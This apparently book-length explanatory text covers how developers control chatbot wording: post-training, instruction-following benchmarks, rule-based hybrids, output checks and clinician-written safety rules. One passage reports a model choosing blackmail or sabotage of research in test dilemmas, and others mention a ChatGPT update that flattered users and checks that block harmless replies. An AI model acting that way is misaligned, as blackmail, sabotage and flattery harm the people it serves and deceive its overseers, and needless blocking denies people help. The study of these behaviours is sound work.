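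The most instructive failure was the attempt to control relatedness. After reading 100 examples, See and colleagues chose a setting at which replies seemed to ignore the user less often. Crowdworkers rated this version a slightly worse listener than the one without the control, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41. The researchers suspect that the control led to riskier, more unusual wording. It did increase measured relatedness, but that measure was a poor proxy for listening.

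These results predate large prompted models, and See later wrote that beam search was a key cause of the repetition. Developers now get most of the same control from post-training.

### Training on preferred replies

Post-training does not need a label for every attribute. OpenAI's process starts with fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal replies, according to a description that Willison (2025) quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI published the description after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raises the probability of the better ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

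A short program can grade compliance with many wording rules. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) attached rules, such as a maximum number of sentences, to ordinary requests. They had the model write 16 replies to each request and rewarded it for the rules it met. This training raised the score of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 25.5% to 44.6% on a test of unfamiliar rules. On rules about individual words, its score rose from 7% to 48%.

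The training had drawbacks that would matter to an airline. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on that lower range, although only the number in the rule differs. The training also lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat replies, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Models trained this way tended to prioritise the rule over the recipe, whereas many other models did the opposite. An airline that rewarded its model only for including "within 14 days" could expect the phrase to appear where it is irrelevant, such as in answers about baggage. The researchers suggest rewarding general quality as well.

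### How precisely current models follow instructions

Most companies never train a model and instead write instructions in the system prompt, such as "State the 14-day deadline in every refund answer, and never describe a refund as guaranteed." Such an instruction works much like a control label written in ordinary words, except that this particular label may never have appeared in the network's training data.

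IFBench tests how well models follow rules that are new to them. Its predecessor, IFEval, used 25 types of rule, and many models scored above 80%, including one with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues thought the models had become good at those 25 types rather than at following instructions in general. They wrote 58 new types, covering counting, ratios, words, sentences, formats, copying from the prompt and a few special cases, and added them to 300 requests from real conversations with chatbots.

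*IFBench*, a test from the research institute Ai2, gives models prompts with rules for how to write the reply. One rule requires two statements for every question. Others require sentences of equal length, forbid neighbouring words that start with the same letter, or fix the exact position of a keyword (Ai2, 2026). A program checks the reply. A model passes a prompt only if it meets every rule in it, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page.

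In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. By late November 2026, Grok 4.3 (Medium) led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Most of the improvement came by May 2026, when Grok 4.20 already led with 82.9%.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it follows precise instructions. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had 57 points on Artificial Analysis' overall capability index. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, Gemini scored 77.1%, while Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. GPT-5.5, which ranked above Gemini and Opus 4.7 on the index, scored 75.9%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers train hardest for coding and tool use, which rarely makes models better at following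 precise instructions. His explanation probably still applies, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models and the ranking may have changed.

Models most often break rules about the makeup of words and sentences. After its extra training, Tülu met 64% of IFBench's format rules but only 48% of its word rules and 37% of its sentence rules. These rules depend on the whole reply, including parts the network has not written yet. A ban on "guaranteed" is much simpler, so 83% is not a good estimate of the chance that a good model will respect an airline's ban on the word.

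IFBench is also easier than the airline's task in other ways. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, points out that IFBench has at most two rules per prompt and that each applies to the whole reply. A company's system prompt may contain dozens of rules, some of which apply to only part of a reply. If a passenger asks about refunds and baggage, the deadline belongs in the part about refunds and would be false in the part about baggage. *LIFT*'s benchmark includes rules for parts of a reply and rules about what the reply must contain.

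### Many rules in one prompt

If a model obeys each of n rules independently with probability p, the chance that a reply obeys all of them is pⁿ. With 20 rules and a 98% success rate on each, that chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about one reply in three breaks at least one rule.

| Success rate per rule | 5 rules | 20 rules | 50 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
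| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To obey all 20 rules in 99% of replies, the model would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If a few confusing messages cause most of the failures, the failures are concentrated in a small number of replies, and more of the rest are clean. If the model follows each of 20 rules in 98% of replies, the share of clean replies could range from 60%, if no two failures occur in the same reply, to 98%, if all the failures coincide. Many rules are also irrelevant to most replies. The model is unlikely to promise a refund when answering a question about seat width, so the airline should count only the rules that a given reply could plausibly break.

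The formula also wrongly assumes that p stays the same as the prompt grows. Distyl AI asked 20 leading models from seven providers to write a business report containing every keyword on a list. Performance fell as the list got longer, in three patterns depending on the model, and the models were more likely to follow earlier instructions. An airline that adds ten rules on tone at the top of its prompt may therefore make the model less likely to follow a legal rule at the bottom.

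Pyatkin and colleagues gave five older open models prompts with up to five rules each, and the models followed all the rules in only 6% to 26% of replies. Current models do much better, and researchers now test them with longer lists of rules. *LIFT* describes MOSAIC, a 2026 benchmark of 4,000 prompts with up to 20 rules each, though the rules cover only format, style and structure.

### When the operator and the user want different things

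Rules can also conflict with what the customer asks for. Suppose the airline's system prompt forbids the word "guaranteed", and a passenger writes "One word only: is my refund guaranteed?" The reply "Yes" is one word and avoids "guaranteed", but it still makes the promise that the lawyers wanted to prevent. To answer correctly, the model has to exceed the passenger's one-word limit.

The network receives the operator's instructions and the passenger's message in one context. Developers post-train models to give the operator priority, but this priority is only a learned tendency. Ordinary software can use a separate check to keep a customer out of a staff account, but the basic generation loop has no such check to enforce the operator's priority.

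IFBench offers little evidence on this kind of conflict, because it puts both the rules and the request in the user's message. Its closest case is the tiramisu example, in which training changed which of two incompatible demands the model met. A model that follows the airline's instructions over a user's conflicting request may therefore do the opposite after an update, even if the system prompt is unchanged.

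Some operators create the problem with their own instructions. xAI blamed part of Grok's failure in July 2025 on an instruction to reflect the tone of a post, which let users' messages set the style of the replies. An airline can reduce conflicts by stating in the prompt which demand takes priority, for example "State the conditions of a refund even if the customer asks for a one-word answer", though the model will sometimes fail to follow that rule too.

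### Why local edits spread

Steering one attribute can change another even when nobody retrains the network. In the PersonaChat experiment, the setting meant to put a question in every reply did so in 97.7% of them. When See and colleagues added a penalty on repetition, the share fell to 79.7%. The penalty applied to pairs of words that the chatbot had used before, and many questions contain the same pairs, such as "do you" and "what is". The researchers then let the chatbot write drafts without the penalty and applied it only when choosing among the finished ones. This raised the share to 99.5%, with slightly more repetition. They could find and repair the fault because each feature had its own term in the formula.

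Training leaves no such term to inspect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how frequent use of the word "goblin" spread through several versions of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175%. The company later traced most of this to "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere.

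A reward in training, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, had been giving higher grades to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. Yet as the mentions increased in those replies, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instructions. The company thinks a feedback loop then made things worse:

1. The reward favours playful replies, and some of these contain the word.
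2. The model uses the word more often.
3. Developers reuse some of the model's replies as training examples.
4. The next round of training makes the word more likely still.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had that personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added a prompt instruction, quoted by PC Gamer, not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction covers all animals rather than one word, and the model has to interpret the exception. An airline that copied it would rely on that exception whenever a passenger asked about travelling with a dog.

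This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include an experiment that trains the same model with and without the reward. But the proportions are hard to explain any other way. The case is also more useful because the word is harmless, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to change what ordinary users read about goblins.

Training can also spread less far than developers want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that concerns conduct rather than wording. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas that offered a chance to blackmail someone or sabotage research. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

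The most efficient training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, looked quite different from the test. It brought misbehaviour close to zero with a small fraction of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test could reduce misbehaviour on the test without improving results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for some narrow faults, and a single unwanted phrase is presumably one of them.

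Training against a specific fault can also carry over as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on larger models, and largely preserved general ability. Predicting such effects is still a research problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment.

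The goblins spread to replies they were not meant for, while the good behavior in the training examples did not carry over to many of the replies it was meant for. In both cases, the developers could not tell from the training data how far a change would spread, so they had to measure it. A company that edits a system prompt has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the new sentence is in the context of every later reply. But the company can delete the sentence, which is much easier than removing a habit from a network.

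### Is a very high success rate enough?

Instructions are probably now enough for most wording rules. Most of the rules a company cares about are simple, and current models handle these far better than IFBench's puzzles. Unlike a word ban, an instruction can also express a meaning. A model that follows "Do not promise a refund" can avoid other wordings of the promise and still warn customers that refunds are not guaranteed. The instruction takes a minute to write and works in situations nobody foresaw. Some lapses also do customers no harm, such as calling a "booking" a "reservation" once in a thousand replies.

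The argument against relying on training and instructions is that the company cannot be sure they work. Staff can search a template system's templates to check whether it can ever send "guaranteed", but with a neural generator they can only sample replies. If 1,000 test replies contain no violation, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, because a system with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 10,000 refund answers a month, that would be 30 violations. This estimate assumes that the test messages resemble real ones, but they will not resemble messages from customers who try to talk the model into a promise. The result applies only to the model and prompt tested, so the company has to test again after an update to either.

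The second argument seems decisive for the few sentences that create a legal obligation or could endanger someone, but rather weak for everything else. Better models narrow the gap, since a violation rate of 0.001% would be tolerable for almost any wording. But to establish that rate with the same confidence, the company would need about 300,000 test replies without a violation, and would need to repeat the test after each update. For the refund deadline, writing the sentence once and having software insert it takes less work.

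## Rules and checks around a neural generator

In a hybrid system, written rules fix part of the reply or the course of the dialogue, and a neural model does the rest. An airline has a hybrid system, for example, if software inserts its refund deadline and a neural generator writes the rest of the reply. Rules can also select all the facts before the model starts writing, determine which question comes next in a conversation, or check the draft before the customer reads it.

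### Rules for the facts, a model for the wording

The refund grammar described earlier permitted "Yes, within 9999 days", and the solution was to build a new grammar from the booking record for each reply. In *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind at Microsoft to answer questions about a user's calendar. They wanted every reply to be true, and designers to be able to correct a bad reply without changing the assistant's behaviour elsewhere.

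The assistant first translates the question into a small program and runs it. For "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?", the program looks up tomorrow's events and tests whether there are any. Hand-written rules then turn the program and its results into possible replies. One of these rules, in simplified notation, is:

```
PRODUCES   a whole sentence
IF         the program is findEventsOnDate(date)
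COMPUTE    num   = number of events found
           event = first event found
TEMPLATE   I found {num} event {date}. It's {event}.
```

This resembles the airline's template R1, but {date} and {event} are more than gaps for data. Each calls on further rules, which may offer several descriptions of the same date or event. The software keeps applying rules until nothing is left to describe, and the result is a grammar for this one reply. For a calendar with a single event tomorrow, the grammar might look like this (the event and the wording are invented):

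```
reply  ->  "Yes, I found one event " date ". It's " event "."
        |  "Looks like it."
date   ->  "tomorrow"  |  "on Tuesday"
event  ->  "the product meeting"  |  "the product meeting at 10 AM"
```

The grammar permits 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 replies, and all five are true if the rules describe the program's results correctly. Real grammars permit far more replies, so a neural model generates the reply by beam search while a parser excludes every token that cannot lead to a permitted reply.

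The system includes a language model because the rules guarantee truth but not good English. The rule above can produce "I found 2 event on Monday", since it doesn't check whether the number is one. Other rules can combine into "The product meeting on Monday starts on Monday". Rule writers could prevent such sentences with more specialised rules, but this kind of detail makes rule-based systems very laborious to build. A language model gives awkward sentences a low probability, so the writers can leave most of the grammar and style to it.

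Fang and colleagues tested the system on 297 calendar questions. Three crowd workers judged each reply, and the majority answer counted.

| How the system chose the reply | True | Relevant | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the grammar | 92.3% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| Model without the grammar | 82.2% | 93.3% | 98.7% |
| Model restricted to the grammar | 91.6% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Reference replies | 92.3% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

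The combination was about as truthful as the rules alone and as grammatical as the model alone. The unconstrained model had the correct results in its prompt, yet the crowd workers found false information in more than one in six of its replies. When a user asked about "Sunday the 3rd", for example, the model gave the date as 3 May instead of 3 March.

The combination's score of 91.6% was close to the 92.3% scored by the reference replies, which experts had checked. The references scored below 100% because the crowd workers' votes failed to confirm 23 of the 297 as true. Fang and colleagues examined these 23 and attributed them to arguably bad data (9), mistakes by the crowd workers (8) and tied votes (6). Even a perfect system would probably have scored about 92% on this test, so the combination's score does not mean that 8.4% of its replies were false. The researchers also compared 100 replies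 from each system with the references and found 19 untruths from the unconstrained model and none from the combination.

In the same comparison, the combination left out information from the reference reply more often than the unconstrained model did, in 11 cases compared with 3. One user asked, "Can you find me any events during last March?" The unconstrained model named an event that wasn't in the calendar, while the combination answered "Looks like it," which was true but of little use. In 7 of the 11 cases, the combination had replaced a false answer with a short one.

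Rule writers can prevent such omissions, because they decide which replies the grammar permits. If every refund reply in the airline's grammar includes the deadline, the model cannot leave it out. Rule writers can also require a reply to mention what the system did as well as the result. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant mishears a name and creates a meeting with Tara Smith instead of Sarah Smith. A brief confirmation would hide the mistake, but a reply that names Tara Smith lets the user notice it. For the same reason, a refund answer should name the ticket it is about.

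Some of the researchers wrote 187 rules in a matter of hours, enough to produce every reference reply in 8,938 training examples and 1,041 validation examples. A model constrained by the grammar and trained on 3% of the training examples scored almost as well on similarity to the reference replies as an unconstrained model trained on all of them (BLEU 0.73 against 0.77). But the rule writers could see the validation examples as well as the training examples, and they wrote rules for only part of the original dataset. The test therefore does not measure how well the rules work on questions their writers did not anticipate.

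A smaller experiment used MultiWOZ, a standard collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels. With only 14 rules, all 100 of the system's replies were true, compared with 89 out of 100 for an existing neural system. A reply counted as true if it agreed with the action the existing system had chosen, whether or not that action was right.

The neural network in these experiments had 220 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Newer models copy facts from their prompts more reliably, so a grammar would probably prevent fewer errors today. It would still prevent some, since even the leading model in Singh and colleagues' 2026 benchmark got some values wrong. The grammar's guarantee also stays the same when the company switches models.

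### Scripted conversations with neural sentences

In small talk there is no database result to report, so software cannot work out the true replies in advance. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2022), Chi, Paranjape and colleagues describe Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that held about a thousand conversations a day with users of Amazon's Alexa. It had a separate module for each subject, such as food, films or the news, and most modules followed a tree of hand-written steps. All the modules processed each message in parallel. The module that had answered last normally kept replying until its script ran out or another module took over.

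Inside these scripts, people wrote part of a sentence and a neural model supplied the rest:

| Method | Written by people | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening | That sounds frustrating. I hope that | she feels better soon. |
| Fixed opening | (after praise for the user's choice of sandwich) I especially love | mine with a little cheese and bacon! |
| Template with a gap | I love how [actor] acted in [film], especially their | ability to freeze time. |

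A fixed opening is easy to implement because the software places the words in the reply and the model continues from them. The opening always appears exactly as written and steers what follows, but does not control it. In the last example, where the actor was Keanu Reeves and the film was *The Matrix*, the sentence credits the actor with a power that only a character could have. It is safer for an airline to end the opening with a complete sentence, because "This fare is non-refundable, but" is likely to lead the model to invent an exception.

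The chatbot Chirpy Cardinal let users chat freely with a neural model. These conversations were fluent at first but deteriorated quickly, so the software ended them after five turns. When users described personal problems, free generation risked toxic replies, so the developers wrote questions such as "When did you start feeling this way?" and openings for the model to complete. They also blocked certain words, but warned that a badly designed blocklist can stop people from discussing subjects that matter to their communities.

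Current models can chat coherently for much longer than five turns, so developers have less reason to script small talk. Scripting is more justified for conversations that end in a decision, such as whether a customer gets a refund.

### The model interprets and written rules decide

In many newer designs, the neural model's main job is to understand the customer. Written rules choose the questions and reach the conclusion.

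Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, built a prototype of this kind for Danish public services. Their main example is an 11-page Covid-19 guideline for people who had been close to someone infected. They translated it into a graph of questions and actions. The links between them determine which must come first, which become obligatory and which no longer apply. A conversation repeats five steps:

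1. The rule engine picks the next question, such as "Do you live with the infected?"
2. The user chooses one of the listed answers or types a reply, for example "No way, it is my neighbor".
3. The model converts the reply into a permitted value, in this case "No". If the reply also seems to answer other open questions, the user has to confirm those answers.
4. Software checks that the value has the right type, such as a date or one of the listed options.
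5. The engine records the value and works out which questions are now open. When no obligatory question is left, it returns the conclusion.

The model cannot skip an obligatory question or reach a conclusion that the rules do not permit, but it can still misread the user. If it had interpreted the reply about the neighbour as "Yes", the engine would have applied the rules correctly to a false fact. The type check would not have caught the error, because "Yes" is a permitted answer. The prototype therefore displays the model's interpretation below each reply, and the user can click to correct it. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only if the user reads the interpretation.

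Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet evaluated the prototype. They plan to test it on invented cases that case workers have reviewed. They also report that graphs with more than 20 to 30 activities become hard to understand, so this design still requires writing and maintaining rules.

The design would suit the passenger who wrote "My father is in hospital and I can't fly on Thursday". A model could record a refund request, a travel date and illness in the family, and a program following the airline's rules could then ask for the ticket number and apply the fare conditions. The final answer could come from a template. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes a commercial variant in which one component turns the customer's words into a sequence of commands, so the message doesn't have to fit a single predefined intent. A dialogue manager then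 carries out the commands under written business rules.

Developers can also divide the work in other ways. In *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026), people wrote the main questions and the conditions for moving on, and the model checked whether a learner's answer was relevant and wrote a follow-up question if it was not. *clem:todd* (2025) provides a way to compare systems whose steps run in a fixed order, systems in which a language model chooses the next step, and single models that do everything.

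Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, measured the effect of a written flow. In their system, one model phrases each question, a second model judges whether the person's reply answers it, and the flow's rules decide what happens next. In one example, an applicant is asked "Which Master do you mean?" and replies "the Master". The second model returns "not answered", so the system asks again. After a second such reply, the rules pass the applicant to an admissions officer.

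The researchers simulated intake interviews with 4 to 96 questions. The hybrid reached the right decision in all 770 runs. A model that was given the same rules and ran the interview alone was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and in 31 of 60 with 96 questions. Of its 50 errors in these two groups, 45 were unsafe.

These results fit the earlier pⁿ formula for prompts with many rules, with p as the success rate per question. A success rate of 65% over 64 questions gives p = 0.65^(1/64), or about 99.3%, and the result for 96 questions gives about the same value. The model handled almost every question correctly but still failed almost half of the long interviews. The flow helps because the model never has to keep track of 96 rules at once. It also makes smaller models usable. In tests of single decisions, a model with 9 billion parameters was good enough for the hybrid, while no model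 of up to 70 billion parameters met the researchers' standard alone.

However, a flow is not always better. In a simulation of telephone triage, where staff decide how urgently a caller needs care, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in only 243. Handschuh and colleagues read the judge's recorded verdicts and reasons and found that all the hybrid's errors had the same cause. After they corrected the judge in one place, the hybrid was about as accurate as the model alone. It was right in 278 of 280 runs and in 199 of 200 with new callers.

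The triage test supports the hybrid mainly because its errors were easy to find and repair, whereas a single network doesn't allow such local corrections. The interview results are stronger evidence on accuracy, but 770 correct runs are compatible with an error rate of about 0.4%. The researchers also developed the rule engine they were testing. The tests used simulated people, and real callers might confuse the judge in more ways.

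### Checking a draft before sending it

A company can also let the model write the whole reply and then run an output check, which is a rule or model that inspects the draft and can block or replace it. If the check rejects a draft, the company uses a fallback, which is a scripted reply or a handover to a human.

Arun, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG*, describe such a system at Facebook. It answered questions in four domains: alarms, the time, reminders and the weather. The neural models were only about 2 megabytes each, small enough to answer quickly. Their input was a tree of labelled facts, and they had to generate the same labels along with the words. A simplified weather example is:

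```
Input:   INFORM[ temp_low[20] temp_high[45]
                 date_time[next weekend] ]

Output:  INFORM[ date_time[next weekend] expect a low of
                 temp_low[20] and a high of temp_high[45] ]
```

At run time, software compares the labels in the output with those in the input. Labels at the same level may appear in a different order, but none may be missing or added. Here all three facts appear, so the reply passes, and the user would see the words without the labels. If the model left out the high temperature, the check would fail and the system would use a template instead, giving the user a less natural but correct sentence.

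With all the training data, the best of five training runs gave these results on test questions:

| Domain | Training examples | Replies that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5,530 | 100% |
| Alarms | 7,163 | 99.8% |
| Reminders | 9,716 | 99.3% |
| Weather | 25,390 | 91.4% |

Weather was the most complex domain, with thousands of possible situations. About 8.6% of replies to weather questions would have come from templates. The company still needed templates as a reserve, but they no longer had to provide variety or sound natural in every case.

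In the researchers' experience, a reply that failed the check was always wrong, but one that passed was not always acceptable. In the time domain, a reply could pass with the wrong tense. In the reminder domain, 96.3% of one model's replies passed the check, but people accepted only 84.0% of its replies to 150 of the hardest inputs. Many of the bad replies had facts in an unsuitable order, which the check permits. The two percentages come from different sets of inputs, so the gap overstates how often the check missed an error in ordinary use.

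Reiter considered this a sensible approach for consumer products, where accuracy matters but an occasional lapse is acceptable. He did not think it would work in his own fields, where high accuracy matters most. He judged that the check finds errors in names and numbers and perhaps some wrong words, but misses other wrong words and statements that mislead in context. This suggests that the airline could use the approach for subjects such as in-flight meals, where a slight error does little harm, but not for refunds, where a missing condition could lead to a passenger losing the refund.

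The large general models that most developers now use do not need labelled output, but software can still compare the amount and deadline in a draft with the booking record. This check would catch €128 where the record has €182, but it would miss an error such as "You do not need to apply by 14 May" because the date is correct.

### Repairing and replacing rejected drafts

When a draft fails, the system can ask the model to try again before using the fallback. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt produces the same draft, so the new request has to add something. Handschuh and colleagues recommend sending back the faulty draft with a description of the problem, and limiting the number of attempts. When they had a model draft formal rules, naming the required correction raised successful repairs from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The sample is small, and a program can identify a missing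 full stop in a formal rule more easily than a misleading sentence in a refund answer.

The right response depends on why a draft failed:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | State the problem and ask again, up to a limit |
| Statement without support in the source | Reject the statement |
| Forbidden action or content | Refuse it and tell the model why |
| Missing information | Identify what is missing and treat the answer as unknown |
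| The model or the check did not respond | Stop and record the failure |
| Plausible but wrong | A check of the draft alone cannot detect this |

An answer can pass a check and still be wrong, as in the last row. A second source or a person has to catch such errors.

A simple programming mistake, treating a missing verdict as approval, can make a check useless. If an airline's checking model is unavailable for ten minutes, for example, every draft reaches customers unchecked during that time. Handschuh and colleagues saw two versions of this mistake at a programming competition. One system recorded an unreachable judge as "yes", and another classified an unreadable reply as "clean". They recommend a rule under which the strictest verdict always applies and a missing verdict counts as cautious.

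The fallback also has to give useful answers. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built for an archive of the American civil rights movement in South Carolina. A language model drafts each answer, and the software uses keywords to estimate the question's risk and separately estimates its confidence in the draft. If the question seems risky or confidence is low, the system uses a rule-based component with answers that experts have written or reviewed.

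For questions with no single right answer, three history students wrote independent answers, a scholar combined them, and another expert assessed the result. The purely rule-based version scored best on 50 factual questions, and the hybrid came second. But the researchers had built the rule-based version from these same questions, so the test mainly measured whether it could find a stored answer. It would have no comparable answer to a new question. An airline's fallback has the same limit, since "Please contact our staff" helps only if staff are available.

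### The arithmetic of checking

A check that sounds very accurate can still reject mostly good replies. Suppose a company sends 1,000,000 replies and the model's drafts are bad in 0.5% of cases. The check catches 95% of the bad drafts and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones. (These rates are invented.)

| | Bad drafts | Good drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4,750 | 9,950 | 14,700 |
| Sent | 250 | 985,050 | 985,300 |
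| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The check reduces the number of bad replies customers receive from 5,000 to 250, and the share of bad replies among those sent from 0.5% to about 0.025%. But only 4,750 of the 14,700 blocked drafts, or 32%, were actually bad. If every blocked draft goes to an employee who needs five minutes to answer the customer, the work takes 1,225 hours.

Good drafts outnumber bad ones, so even a small share of the good drafts is a large number. A better model increases this imbalance. If 0.05% of drafts are bad, the same check lets 25 bad replies through and blocks 475 bad drafts and 9,995 good ones, so fewer than 5% of the blocked drafts are bad. Employees who review blocked drafts may come to assume that the check is wrong and approve the bad ones too.

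Adding a second check lets fewer bad replies through but blocks more good ones. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first, the two make mistakes independently, and the company blocks any draft that either one rejects. Then only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the bad drafts pass, which is about 12 of the original 5,000. The share of good drafts wrongly blocked rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, or about 19,800 drafts.

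The gain from a second check is probably smaller in practice, because checks tend to miss the same drafts. Two language models that read only the reply will both accept a plausible deadline that is wrong. The company gains more from a second check that uses other information, such as the booking record. Handschuh and colleagues likewise recommend combining rules applied to structured data with a model that reads the text, and measuring how many cases each new check holds back.

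Whether a check is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking two good refund answers to stop one false promise may be acceptable if an employee quickly answers the customers instead. The same tradeoff is probably not acceptable for questions about opening hours. Wrongly blocking a draft also does harm if the customer urgently needed the information in it. These mistakes may affect some groups more than others, since toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text about minorities more often than other text.

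### Rules written by clinicians

Mental-health chatbots are a hard case for all of this, because both a missed danger and a needless refusal can hurt someone. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues tried to let clinicians rather than software developers decide what a chatbot's replies must contain. The clinicians were two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology who belonged to the research team. They rated example conversations, settled disagreements about the rules and arrived at four checks:

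| Check | The reply fails if | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | the user is in crisis or the conversation is about self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | replaces the reply with a message that lists resources |
| Referral | the severity is moderate or higher, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | adds a referral line |
| Medication | the reply names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | replaces the reply |
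| Non-reinforcement | the conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or approves of the behaviour | replaces the reply |

(988 is the American suicide and crisis line, and 911 is the emergency number.)

The rules use sixteen facts about the user's message and the reply. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, determines fifteen of them by answering questions such as whether the user mentions a lethal means of suicide. Ordinary software determines the last one by searching the reply for "988" and "911". If the model cannot determine a fact, the system assumes the more cautious value. For example, it treats an uncertain sign of crisis as a crisis and an uncertain referral as missing.

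Because the rules are formal, the researchers could prove statements about them. They used a solver, a program that searches for a combination of facts that would violate a statement. If none exists, the statement is proven. One of the seven proven statements is that a conversation about disordered eating never triggers the first check unless the user is in crisis, an exception one of the clinicians asked for. Another program checked that each of the 393,216 valid combinations of facts leads to exactly one outcome. Clinicians can repeat the proofs within seconds after changing a rule. The proofs do not cover whether the model has determined the facts correctly.

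Lyu and colleagues compared this system with a simpler one, in which the same Llama model is given the rules and judges whether a reply violates them. The two systems agreed on the outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. Part of the disagreement came from an error by the judging model. Of 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, it marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When asked only whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, the same model answered yes for 54. The rule-based system cannot make this mistake, because it uses software to search replies for crisis resources.

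The judging model did better on other measures. The clinicians had labelled 94 of the user messages, but not the replies. The researchers combined these labels with a text search of the replies and counted 13 replies that lacked a needed crisis resource and 81 that did not.

| Crisis-resource check | Rule-based system | Judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems missed | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| False alarms | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
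| Share of alarms that were correct | 11 of 50 (22%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |

On another 50 conversations chosen as harmless, the rule-based system blocked 22 replies and the judging model only 4. Crises are rarer in ordinary use than in this sample, so, as in the calculation above, an even smaller share of each system's alarms would be correct.

The most useful result for anyone who maintains such a system is that it blocked more replies after a revision. The clinicians changed some rules, and the team reworded the questions for the fact-finding model to match. On 500 health questions that the researchers had not used before, the share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0% (30 to 80 replies). Safety classifiers had mostly considered these borderline questions harmless, so most of the extra blocks were probably unnecessary.

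The researchers could separate the two causes by combining the old and new facts with the old and new rules:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the old questions | 30 blocked | almost unchanged (1 outcome differed) |
| Facts from the new questions | 74 blocked | 80 blocked |

Nearly all of the increase came from the new wording of the questions. After the definition of acute distress became narrower, the model often failed to give a usable answer about it, and the cautious default treated each of these cases as a crisis. These cases accounted for 56 of the 80 blocked replies. The written rules changed behaviour only where the clinicians intended, but the prompt had side effects, as any prompt does. An airline that puts a neural interpreter in front of its refund rules should therefore retest the interpreter after every change to the prompt's wording.

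With the cautious default, the system blocked 80 of the 500 replies, added a referral line to 364 and left only 56 unchanged. If unknown facts had counted as harmless, it would have blocked 24. Sending every unknown fact to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500 conversations. The researchers showed these figures to the clinicians, who kept the default, although nobody has shown that it catches crises the alternatives would miss.

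The rules can also be too literal. A reply that warns "1,200 calories is too low" fails the last check because it contains a number. The clinicians knew this and chose the strict reading for now. The search for 988 has the opposite weakness, since a reply that discouraged someone from calling 988 would still pass. A ban on "guaranteed" has the first problem, and a required "within 14 days" has the second.

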